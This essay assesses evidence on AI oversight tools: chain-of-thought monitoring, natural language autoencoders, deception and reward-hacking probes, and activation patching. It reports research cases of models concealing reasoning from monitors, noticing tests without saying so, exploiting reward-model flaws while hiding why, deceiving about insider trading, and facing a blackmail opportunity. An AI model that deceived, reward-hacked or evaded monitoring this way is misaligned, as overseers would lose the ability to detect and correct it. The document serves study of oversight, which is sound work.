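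AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly for misconduct that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trends will reverse on their own. Developers are also working on monitors that read a model's internal activity.

### Results that expire

A monitorability score describes a model that its developer may replace within months, and even a sound score can be a bad forecast of how monitorable the replacement will be. By contrast, Madry and colleagues' 2018 image classifier has much the same robust accuracy today as when RobustBench first listed it, because its weights have not changed.

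In March 2026, OpenAI tested whether several frontier models could control their own reasoning and found that they were surprisingly bad at it. OpenAI called this good news for monitoring, since such models might also be unable to disguise their reasoning. By December, AISI reported that newer models had improved. Cheng also points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro had very strong control over its reasoning, stronger than any model current that autumn, and that nobody noticed at its release because the test did not yet exist. A forecaster who relied on the March result would have been wrong about this model from another developer as well as about later models.

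METR's 2025 finding could also become less useful while remaining true. It found that a monitor can usually detect when a model is doing something that it needs written reasoning to do, but newer models may need written reasoning for fewer tasks. If some misconduct takes about as much thought as a 20-minute competition problem, the models AISI tested earlier would probably have had to write out their reasoning, but GPT-6 Astra might not. Competition mathematics is only a rough stand-in for planning misconduct, but a forecaster should check whether each new model still needs written reasoning instead of assuming the old detection rate applies.

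Tests can become outdated, as can their results. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 used hints in prompts much less often than earlier models, and in some settings hardly at all, so the usual faithfulness tests had few cases to score. A model that ignores a professor's hint may be just as able to hide some other influence.

AISI's researchers had at least written down their expectations in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published in May 2026, which drew on 25 interviews with experts to describe how oversight might get worse. The December tests confirmed the direction, but some of the change came faster than the researchers had expected.

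Findings that a model is hard to monitor can also go out of date. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) added a stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. This stage uses no monitor, so the model gets no practice at evading one. Monitorability improved in all three models they tested, whose reasoning had become less monitorable through compression, training against a monitor or training on artificial documents. These tests were small-scale, and the causes of the problem were known. None covered the different problem of a frontier model that has become harder to monitor because it no longer needs to write its reasoning down.

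## Tools that turn a model's internal activity into text

If a model no longer writes down its reasoning, a monitor has to look for it in the model's activations, the lists of numbers that sparse autoencoders take as input. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool built at Anthropic that translates an activation into a few short paragraphs of English. Re-tests since the paper's publication in May 2026 have had mixed results, so it is too early to say how well the tool will hold up under further testing.

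### From numbers to words and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) learns to copy its input, as a sparse autoencoder does, but the information has to pass through a piece of English text instead of a list of features. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation h and writes a text about it. The reconstructor reads only that text and produces ĥ, a guess at the original activation. Training minimises the average squared distance between the two:

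L = E[ ‖h − ĥ‖² ]

The reconstructor learns by direct correction towards the right numbers. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, so texts that lead to a closer copy become more likely. The usual measure of progress is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L ÷ (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

Guessing the mean activation every time would score 0, and a perfect copy would score 1.

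A language model that receives an activation in place of a word writes nonsense at first. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and describe what a language model would probably be thinking about at the end of each one. Training both parts on these descriptions usually brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4, and training on the reconstruction error then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The verbalizer starts by imitating Claude's guesses about another model's internal activity, and the researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

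### Why a close copy does not make the text true

The training objective does not reward truth or even readability. In early runs without the summaries, some verbalizers ended up writing garbled text while the FVE kept rising.

Readable text can also give the reconstructor enough information to rebuild the right activation, yet be wrong about what that activation does in the model. Similarly, a hotel porter told to fetch the doctor's blue suitcase will bring the right one even if its owner is a dentist, as long as no other suitcase is blue. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) make the same distinction between identifying an activation and describing it.

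In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) used a released NLA for a Qwen model to test whether replacing one claim at a time with a false alternative made the reconstruction worse. The reconstructions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only 1.6% to 4.2% of the 1,517 claims made a difference when changed, depending on how large a difference counts. Paraphrasing the text did little harm, while masking its content words ruined the reconstruction, so accuracy depended mostly on the text's general topic.

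Dingeto calls his central figure of about 2% a lower bound, because a related control succeeded only 28% of the time in recovering a topic known to be in the activation. Dividing 2% by 28%, a crude correction, would still give only about 7%. The other claims may be true, but a good reconstruction score is no evidence that they are.

He also trained NLAs on artificial data for which he knew every fact. In all five standard runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, false statements that the reconstructor learned to rely on. A separately trained reconstructor mostly ignored them.

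Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of hidden codes in their own NLAs. The FVE fell only slightly when they paraphrased the texts, shuffled the bullet points or translated everything into French. This is good evidence against codes that depend on spelling or word order, but weaker evidence against the kind that Dingeto found, because translation preserves the meaning of a false statement.

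### What the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 turned up

The most persuasive examples come from Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Opus 4.6. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in another language. It replied in Russian to one message that mentioned vodka, and still did when the researchers changed the vodka to champagne. The NLA's text was already describing the user as a native Russian speaker before the word "vodka" appeared. In five such transcripts, each with a different language, the text mentioned the language well before the model switched to it.

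This led the researchers to suspect that some training data paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language. They looked for such data and found it, so an NLA can help people find a real fault. But the example lacks a baseline, because someone who saw the model answer English prompts in Russian might have searched for mismatched training data without the NLA.

In another case, Claude had to report the result of a calculation done with a tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's text suggested that Claude had relied on an answer it had worked out beforehand. An attribution graph, produced by a different method, supported this account.

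Researchers can also edit the NLA's text to try to steer the model. In one example, Claude was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit in the text with a mouse, turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to Claude's activity. The new rhyme involved a mouse or a house, but the method worked only about half the time.

In another case, Claude gave even numbers when its instructions showed a reward for them, although the user had asked for an odd one. A similar edit, changing "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text, made odd answers more common than a random change of the same kind did. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and did not seem to replicate on the public version of the model.

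Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did more than most researchers who present vivid examples, because they checked each NLA account by another method. But they chose the cases to show what NLAs can do, so the cases are evidence that NLAs can do these things and can't be used to estimate how often an NLA's account would pass such a check.

### Invented details

NLA output includes fabricated claims. For a passage about Korean historical records, one output mentioned a reference to a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage did not contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such false claims at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat throughout training. They advise users to trust general themes more than details, and to give more weight to a claim that appears at several neighbouring tokens.

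Both rules come from claims about the passage that anyone can check by reading it. A safety team is more interested in claims about what the model believes or intends, which can't be checked that way. The rules may hold for those claims too, but nobody has measured whether they do.

Training a natural language autoencoder (NLA) against false claims can make its text vaguer. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) gives the example of a notice about a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The basic NLA wrongly placed the event at Berkeley and Loyola. Another NLA, penalised for false claims throughout training, described a "likely university setting", which is true but not much use. Penalising false claims only in a short final phase worked better, making the claims considerably more accurate and the text only slightly vaguer.

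### Scores with and without a baseline

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran five tests with answers known in advance, such as whether the text reveals a user's occupation when the model could infer it from the conversation. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models they studied, though some gains were small, such as Opus 4.6's rise from 83% to 86% on one test. The researchers point out that a language model given the whole conversation would probably do well on every test. The tests can therefore show that one NLA is better than another, but they can't show that an NLA is necessary.

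A more useful application is detecting when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't write this down. The researchers took the NLA's text at 50 random tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of these texts mentioned a test. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those 10, the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

For comparison, the same check flagged two of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both of which turned out to be about designing evaluations. With only 50 conversations, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation that scores slightly above 5% is not clearly different from ordinary use. The check also magnifies small errors, because any one of 50 texts is enough to flag a transcript. If the NLA wrongly mentioned a test at 1% of tokens, independently each time, this rule would flag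 39% of transcripts (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

The better evidence is that the measure moved as predicted. It rose when the researchers steered Claude towards believing it was in a test and fell when they steered Claude the other way. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same in all eleven. But in a test that gave Claude a chance to blackmail an engineer, the measure missed a good deal, as the NLA's text mentioned testing less often than Claude did openly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model believes it is being tested.

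Bazzani and Mossing added some of the missing baselines, using the small open model Qwen3-8B. They asked it to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book or an essayist's native language. For almost all of the 32 ways they asked, the model was more accurate when it read an NLA's description of its activations than when it read the document itself. The NLA evidently brought out knowledge that the model had but could not report.

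However, Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than either just by reading the documents. Anyone auditing a small model could use a stronger one instead of the NLA. But the most capable model, which a developer most needs to audit, has no stronger model to audit it, so the comparison with Qwen's own reading may be more relevant than the comparison with Opus.

NLAs look less promising for explaining why a model did something. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether an NLA could detect whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, and performance stopped improving after the first fifth of training. They also cite a study by Adam Karvonen and colleagues that tested whether explanations help predict how editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. In that study, NLAs and several other tools that read activations did no better than reading the transcript alone.

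On two of Bazzani and Mossing's other tests, scores rose early in training and then fell, even as reconstruction kept improving. Google DeepMind had a similar problem with sparse autoencoders, whose reconstruction figures were a poor guide to their usefulness.

### A model with a planted goal

Researchers can check a tool's output against a secret they have planted in a model. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) did this in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, using models that had each learned to conceal a single word. They subtracted the original model's activations from the altered model's and used an NLA to put the difference into words, which revealed the secret word for most of the models.

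Finding a hidden goal is closer to what a safety team has to do. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit flaws in reward models, the models that score answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents about an imaginary Oxford paper that listed 52 such flaws. One was a supposed preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the flaws while concealing why.

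Four teams investigated the model without knowing its goal, and three found it. The team that failed could only talk to the model, without access to its weights or training data. This was a much fairer test than a case study, because the investigators could not choose an example that suited their tools. But the successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the result does not show how much looking inside the model contributed.

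Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built a benchmark from the same model, with an AI agent investigating it. The agent could always talk to the model. To succeed, the agent had to show in its report that the model knew it was exploiting documented flaws in reward models.

| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding an NLA | Effect of adding a sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | Agent could find the root cause | No reliable improvement |
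| Everything | Higher success rate | No reliable improvement |
| Only the pretraining text, including the invented documents | No benefit, since searching was enough | No reliable improvement |

The first row matters most because an outside auditor may not get to see a developer's training data. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and found that the NLA's text described this as a known bias of reward models. The NLA's own training text did not include the invented documents.

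Forecasters should discount these results for several reasons. The evidence comes from one model with one hidden goal. The researchers also trained the NLA at a layer where earlier work had already located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs from a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models, and someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. The researchers had also changed the grading rules, because the old ones gave too little credit for evidence from inside the model. They had a good reason and settled on the new rules before grading all the runs, but the change could only help tools of this kind. NLAs did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the agent found.

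### Deception probes

Using a probe to read a model's activity takes far fewer resources, but researchers need to know what to look for. In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained linear probes to detect deception in Llama 3.3 70B and tested them on new situations, such as one in which the model concealed insider trading. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. The researchers considered this insufficient for a robust defence.

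As with monitors of written reasoning, even a 1% false-alarm rate means that most alarms are false when misconduct is rare. With one deceptive response for every 10,000 ordinary ones, the probe would raise about 100 false alarms for each case it caught. The false-alarm rate was also measured on chat unrelated to deception. Honest talk about lying, or honest work on a stock trade, would be a harder test.

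Later that year Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda argued that researchers lack the examples needed to evaluate such a detector. Each example must be confidently labelled as deceptive or honest. Such labels are hard to assign because a model that follows an instruction to lie may only be role-playing, and a model that says something false may be mistaken. They considered several workarounds and thought them worthwhile but insufficient on their own. If they are right, the 95% to 99% may partly measure how well the probe recognises role-play.

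Reward hacking is easier to label because people can inspect the finished code. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking and that probes can detect it in real time. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so a forecaster should wait for someone else to measure, on other models, how often the probes catch reward hacking and how often they raise false alarms.

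### When AI agents do the interpreting

NLAs produce far more text than people can read, and developers increasingly hand the reading to AI agents. For *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent that designs its own experiments to work out what each part of a circuit does. They tested it on six circuits that people had already explained, including the one that finishes the sentence about Mary and John. The agent agreed with the published explanations fairly often, but the researchers found this less encouraging when they looked more closely.

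A simple baseline did about as well as the agent. The agent made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 for each part it analysed, while the baseline read one fixed set of results and answered in a single pass. The underlying model, Claude Opus 4.1, also showed signs of having memorised at least one of the published explanations, and could guess others from superficial clues.

The published explanations were not always right either. According to one, an attention head attended to the previous token, but when Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, that token got the most attention in only 42% of them. An agent that described this head correctly would have lost marks for contradicting the published explanation. The benchmark with the planted goal avoids some of these problems, because its designers knew the goal and chose an investigator with no knowledge of the original audit game.

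An accurate description of a feature can still point to the wrong part of a model. In a small experiment, Anthropic researchers asked a model the colour of grass and found two features that both seemed to represent green. Suppressing one changed the answer to red, but suppressing the other had no effect because it was mainly used for the numerical colour codes on web pages. The researchers then assembled ten such groups of similar-looking features and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to change the answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, it scored 0.457 when given the texts that activated each feature, and 0.355 when also given the words each feature promotes and the later features it connects to. Ten groups are too few to estimate a rate, but an auditor who reads only descriptions should not assume that those descriptions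 identify causes.

### In use, but not as the main defence

Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey writes that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Lindsey also announces that the company's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely, towards safety work likely to be useful within 6 to 18 months, partly because Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could.

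A developer's decision to use a tool is some evidence that it helps, but weak evidence of how much, since a backup monitor is worth running even if it only occasionally catches something the others miss. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), published a day earlier, describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood. Anthropic's admission deserves more weight than its successes, because a company has little reason to understate its own tools. The admission came less than a month before the start of 2027, the year by which Anthropic's chief executive had hoped interpretability would reliably detect most problems in models. METR had already judged the company's monitoring weaker than public evidence suggested.

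These tests would change a forecast most, with the most informative first:

- An audit of many models, prepared by people who did not build the tool. Some would have hidden goals of different kinds and others would have none. Auditors with an NLA would compete with auditors who could only read transcripts and question the model, and false accusations would count against them. The present benchmark has one model, so even ten would be a great improvement.
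- Detection rates for misconduct that nobody planted, where the code or the logs settle what the model did. False alarms should come from honest work on similar tasks, not from unrelated chat.
- An adaptive test, in which researchers train a model to keep its misconduct out of the NLA's text. In a simpler attack, Dingeto let an adversary edit explanations to raise the reconstruction score while lying, and this removed about 87% of the penalty for the lie.
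- A control test on a network with random weights, along with a check of whether separately trained NLAs give the same account of the same activation. Bazzani and Mossing had to drop one test, on whether a model knows it has fabricated something, from their comparison of NLA designs because the results varied so much from one training run to the next.

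## What held up across the cases and why

Natural language autoencoders are the newest of seven cases in which researchers argued largely from striking examples and others later ran stronger tests. Reasoning has two rows in the table because optimists and sceptics both made claims that needed testing.

| Case | Claim as first made | Kind | First strong test | Years until test | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
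| Saliency maps | Maps mark the pixels that mattered to the network (2013) | Rate | Randomised networks (2018) | 5 | Some maps do depend on the network; they help users only sometimes |
| Adversarial defences | Attackers cannot fool the defended model (2018) | Guarantee | Adaptive attacks (2018) | Under 1 | Adversarial training, with modest robust accuracy |
| Neurons and circuits | Units have clear meanings, and networks store extra features across them (2020) | Existence, often read as a rate | A second collection of texts (2021) | 1 | Curve detectors; the share of clear neurons is disputed |
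| Sparse autoencoders | Features have clear meanings and can steer a model (2023) | Existence, often read as a rate | Strong baselines (2025) | 1.3 | Meaningful features; no advantage over simple methods on known concepts |
| Reasoning: successes | Models can reason through problems (2022) | Rate | 1,205 fresh problems (2024) | 2 | Leading models' scores; some small models lost up to 8 points |
| Reasoning: failures | Models cannot really reason (2024) | In effect a guarantee | Audited questions (2026) | 1.5 | Real mistakes by the models tested; no lasting limit |
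| Written reasoning | Monitors can catch whatever a model must reason about in writing (2025) | Rate | Unmentioned influences on diagnoses (2026) | 1 | Detection of elaborate misconduct, while models still need to write |
| Natural language autoencoders | The text describes what the activation means (2026) | Rate | Changing one claim at a time (2026) | Under 1 | Several real discoveries; individual claims are doubtful |

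The dates involve some judgement because narrower tests came earlier in some cases. The wait for a strong test seems to have shrunk from five years to less than one, but the table can only include claims from 2026 that somebody tested almost at once, so it leaves out any that will wait five years for a test.

Existence claims mostly held up. Nobody has overturned the findings of curve detectors, the Golden Gate Bridge feature or transcripts in which models planned to cheat. The car circuit is the main exception. By Cammarata's account, its connections were real but he and Olah had misread them. So an existence claim still needs checking when it includes an interpretation of the example.

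Claims about rates shrank, usually because someone added a comparison that the first researchers had left out. The comparison was a control test for saliency maps, a baseline for sparse autoencoders, and a set of new problems for small models' mathematics scores. Guarantees mostly failed under adaptive tests.

Part of this pattern follows from the definitions, so it would have been surprising if guarantees had held up better than existence claims. The cases are more informative about rate claims, since re-testing could have raised the rates as often as it lowered them.

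### Two apparent exceptions

Adversarial training held up in a field where most defences failed. Madry and colleagues reported a rate, and later attacks lowered it only slightly. Several of the failed defences also came with rates, but those collapsed because the researchers had tested against weak attacks. To predict whether a claim will hold up, a forecaster therefore needs to know not only what kind of claim it is but also how hard the researchers tried to break their own method. Certified defences held up because they came with a proof.

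Reasoning looks like a bigger exception, because the ability that critics doubted in 2023 grew greatly. Early claims about particular models shrank, as Kosinski's did when he added control stories. But later models exceeded what those claims described, largely because developers could check answers automatically.

Interpretability has no equally easy way to check an explanation, and reconstruction error has been a poor substitute. A forecaster who expects interpretability to repeat the rise in mathematics should first ask what would serve as its answer key.

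### Why random networks give plausible findings

Control tests and baselines matter because a method can produce a convincing result from a network that has learned nothing. In December 2025, Méloux and colleagues offered a general explanation of this problem, which they named after the dead salmon in the brain scanner.

The researchers first ran their own version of the dead salmon study on a language model. They gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a version of BERT with random weights and looked for correlations between its internal activity and whether each review was positive. Some correlations were nominally significant, as expected when researchers check many of them. A standard correction for the number of comparisons should remove these.

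Other false findings survive that correction. Méloux and colleagues trained probes to read the sentiment of 1,000 sentences from each layer of the trained BERT. The probes for every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes for the same layer in 100 randomised copies of BERT. When they repeated the test with parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers beat the random copies. Much of the information is already in the words, and random layers preserve it, so a researcher who compared the probes only with guessing would have wrongly credited it to BERT's training.

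The comparison with random networks yields a simple measure of uncertainty:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) ÷ (1 + number of random networks)

The p-value is roughly how often a network that had learned nothing would do as well as the real one. With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The test is therefore practical for many methods. For large models, Méloux and colleagues suggest versions that need less compute, such as randomising a single block of layers.

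Beating a random network is still weak evidence for an explanation, because several incompatible explanations may all do it. Méloux and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny system in which an input X is either 0 or 1. Two parts, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. If a researcher switches B off, the output still equals X, so A seems to be the whole mechanism, but switching A off instead makes B seem to be the whole mechanism. On the usual test of a circuit, A alone, B alone and the two together all get a perfect score. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't decide between A and B, since they are equally simple.

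If the researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the output becomes 1. It would be 0 if B were the whole mechanism, so this result rules out that explanation. The same experiment on B rules out the explanation that relies on A alone, leaving only the correct one.

There are three proposed reasons why interpretability produces so many plausible findings that later hold up only in part. Many explanations fit the same data. Researchers often don't name an alternative that their explanation has to beat, and they tend to report a single score without saying how much it would change with other data or another random starting point. These reasons fit the cases well. Researchers didn't test guided backpropagation against a random network until 2018, and the published score for the Mary and John circuit depended on how researchers switched off the rest of the model.

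Méloux and colleagues go further and argue that most common questions in interpretability have no unique answer. They use a small system to prove that this can happen, and they cite exhaustive studies that found many incompatible explanations of toy models. No one yet knows how often it happens in large language models. They exempt exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses, so Olah and Jermyn could accept much of their advice.

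### Who gets re-tested

The evidence that Méloux and colleagues cite is mostly a list of published failures. It shows that many methods can mislead, but it can't show what share of them do, because researchers tend to re-test methods they suspect, and a re-test that finds nothing wrong is less interesting to publish.

Suppose 30 out of 100 methods are flawed. A critic who is good at spotting weak methods picks 20 to re-test and finds that 15 are flawed. Even if every experiment is sound, the failure rate in the critic's paper is 75%, while the rate across all 100 methods is 30%.

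A census, which covers every case that meets a rule fixed in advance, avoids the bias of hand-picked examples. Athalye and colleagues tested all the qualifying defences from one conference, so their result, two survivors out of nine, fairly represents that conference. Tramèr and colleagues found that all thirteen defences they tested failed, but they had picked those defences to illustrate different ideas. Croce and Hein tested a broad set of defences, and most of the 49 claims they checked held up to within ten points. These three results differ partly because the defences and the standards for survival differed, so a forecaster can't attribute the whole gap to selection.

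Interpretability has nothing as good. The closest is a survey of claims by Joshi and colleagues, who did not rerun any of the experiments. Forecasters therefore know a fair amount about a few famous methods and much less about the typical paper.

Critics also make mistakes, some of which a careful reader could find by checking the questions. *The Illusion of Thinking*, for example, included unsolvable puzzles. Disputes in which both sides accept the measurements are harder to judge.

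### An illusion, or a fact about the network?

One such dispute concerns activation patching, in which researchers copy part of a model's internal activity from one prompt into another and see whether the answer changes. If a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Paris" after receiving activity from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, that activity presumably carried the location. Researchers can also copy the activity along just one direction, v. Writing h_A for the activity on the prompt they copy from and h_B for the activity on the prompt they copy into, the result is

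h′ = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v, where v has length 1

Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed distributed alignment search, which trains v until copying along it changes the answer in the desired way.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) warned in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this search can find a direction that changes the answer even though the model never uses it. Suppose a layer's activity consists of two numbers and later layers read only the second. The activity is (10, 0) on the Eiffel Tower prompt and (0, 0) on the Colosseum prompt, so this layer doesn't affect which city the model names. Copying the Eiffel Tower activity into the Colosseum run along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 changes (0, 0) to (5, 5). Later layers now receive a 5 instead of the 0 they would receive on either prompt, which activates a dormant pathway and may change the answer.

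Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) published a revised version under the same title, with Geiger as a co-author. They had searched for the information GPT-2 small uses to tell which name comes first in the sentence about Mary and John. In one MLP layer, they found a direction that reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, whereas copying the entire layer increased that preference by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on later layers, the reduction fell to 13.5%. When they replaced the layer's weights with random numbers, they found a direction with an even stronger effect, much as later work by Méloux and colleagues would predict.

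They also described a success, in which a direction in the residual stream reduced the preference by 140.7%, usually reversing the answer. Without its unreadable part, the direction still reduced the preference by 127.5%. They recommend searching the residual stream because the dormant pathway needs a layer that the normal computation can bypass. They expect the illusion to be common in MLP layers but say they have not proved this.

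Geiger also co-wrote *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) with Wu and colleagues. They accept that such directions will be common but reject the word "illusion" because, they argue, the directions reveal real facts about how a network represents information.

One objection in Wu and colleagues' reply is that Makelov and colleagues' test would reject even a correct explanation. Their example is a toy network with three hidden units, whose activity for an input x is (x, 0, x). The output is twice the second unit plus the third, which equals x. Both sides agree that the third unit carries the signal. Copying that unit from a run with an input of 5 into a run with an input of 1 gives the correct output of 5. Wu and colleagues calculate that copying only the readable part of the third unit's direction gives 1.8, so the test would call the third unit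 an illusion.

In this calculation, Wu and colleagues did not rescale the readable part to length 1, as the formula requires, although they note that Makelov and colleagues' code does. With rescaling, the output is 5 and the third unit passes, but so does the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which Makelov and colleagues consider illusory. Both directions fail without rescaling. The test can't tell them apart in this toy network either way, so the objection has some force despite the error. In GPT-2, the test did separate the two directions, since one lost most of its effect and the other lost little.

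Wu and colleagues also think the experiments found very little to explain. The direction with the 46.7% effect changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, whereas they often see much higher figures in their own work, such as about 85%. They point out that a model could lose half its preference by going from 50.5% to 50.25% confidence. That is true, but GPT-2 usually starts with odds of about 27 to 1 in favour of the right name. Losing 46.7% of that preference would bring the odds down to about 6 to 1, which is a substantial drop in confidence even though the answer rarely changes.

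Their best objection is to a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues changed facts that a larger GPT-2 model recalled. Makelov's team trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the training may have produced a direction that only returns one particular answer. The published version of the original paper concedes that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset.

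The two groups' measurements agree closely. Wu and colleagues reran the search on the Mary and John task and changed the model's answer in about 70% of cases in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP layer, compared with 74.8% and 4.2% in the original. The two groups disagree about whether a patch is evidence of how a model normally works if it puts the model in a state that ordinary text never produces.

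### Hidden pathways, planted and natural

Later researchers found ways to measure much of what was in dispute. Christopher Potts, who had signed the reply, co-wrote *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* with Grant, Han and others (2025). They found that several common kinds of intervention push a model outside its natural range of activity. They argue that this can be harmless or seriously misleading, depending on what the researcher wants to claim. If the claim is only that a direction can control the model, an unnatural state may not matter.

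In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on every ordinary test prompt, so the researchers knew that any patch that relied on them was misleading. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", 81% to 100% of the trained search's successes relied mainly on the planted pathways when those pathways pushed individual neurons outside their normal range. The shares were lower on a grammar task, where the model's own signal was stronger. Makelov and colleagues were therefore right that a search will often use a dormant pathway if one is available.

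Planted pathways can't show how common natural ones are, so Liu and Chen also checked the unmodified models. With standard patching methods, at most 0.8% of successes depended heavily on neurons outside their normal range, which supports Wu and colleagues' more relaxed view. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of successes on the grammar task looked suspicious when the researchers barred the search from the most obvious directions.

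The 0.8% figure needs a caveat because the check can miss an entire class of pathways. Liu and Chen also planted pathways in which every neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual. The check caught at most 2.6% of the misleading successes that used these pathways, compared with 80% to 94% of those that used more visible ones.

A simple baseline can also expose a suspicious result. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) studied why a learned direction often changes the answer more than copying the whole state. On one public benchmark, the learned direction typically scored two to three times as high as copying the whole state, and researchers had taken this as a sign that the method was especially good at isolating a concept.

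Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that the effects of perpendicular parts add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of the whole. If copying everything moves the answer by 10 points and one part moves it by 30, the remaining parts must move it back by 20. A search that rewards larger effects will favour directions that leave out the parts pushing the other way. When they changed only the training objective, so that the search aimed for the effect the network itself produces, most of the excess disappeared. The benchmark already included the whole-state baseline, but readers had taken a score above it as a success instead of a warning.

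The critique has influenced at least one later method. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows Makelov and colleagues' advice to patch in the residual stream, and looks for directions that are independent of one another instead of those with the largest effect. The exchange gives forecasters a reason to discount a learned direction heavily if it beats the whole-state copy or was tested on the examples used to train it, but a much weaker reason to doubt activation patching in general.

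## How to calculate a discount

A forecaster can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, to calculate how much to discount a claim that rests on a few hand-picked successes.

Imagine that a paper shows three cases in which a new method succeeded. To keep the sums short, assume that the method is either good, and works on 80% of cases, or poor, and works on 10%. Before opening the paper, the forecaster gave it a 25% chance of being good, which is odds of 1 to 3. Then

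odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = P(three successes to show, if good) ÷ P(three successes to show, if poor)

If the authors tried k cases, they have three successes to show whenever at least three cases worked. For a method that works with probability p, the chance of this is one minus the chances of getting no successes, one or two:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ − kp(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ − ½k(k − 1)p²(1 − p)ᵏ⁻²

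| Cases tried (k) | Chance of three successes, good method | Chance of three successes, poor method | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the method is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 0.1% | 512 | 99% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 7% | 14 | 83% |
| 20 | Over 99.9% | 32% | 3 | 51% |
| 50 | Over 99.9% | 89% | 1.1 | 27% |

The reader sees the same three pictures in every row, but they are close to conclusive if the researcher tried three cases and almost no evidence if the researcher tried fifty. Many AI researchers try well over fifty. Someone who runs a script to draw a heat map for each of a thousand test images has in effect tried a thousand cases.

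The ratio never falls below 1, so hand-picked successes can leave a forecaster at the original 25% but give no reason to go lower. A forecaster who fully discounts the examples for selection therefore ignores them rather than concluding that the method fails.

The 512 is also a best case, because it assumes that the three examples succeed or fail independently. If all three are photographs of the same dog on a plain lawn, a poor method that happens to work on dogs on lawns will succeed on all of them, and the reader learns about as much as from one photograph.

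Forecasters can learn far more from a paper that reports every result. If a paper discloses that exactly three of ten cases worked, the evidence favours the poor method by about 73 to 1, and the probability that the method is good drops below 1%, because a 30% success rate is much closer to 10% than to 80%. If the authors had tried the same ten cases and mentioned only that they tried ten, the forecaster's estimate would have stayed at 83%. This is rather unfair to candid authors, and a good reason not to give silent ones the benefit of the doubt.

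### When nobody reports the number tried

The forecaster usually doesn't know k, but can list plausible values, give each a weight, and average the chance of three successes separately for the good method and the poor one before dividing the averages.

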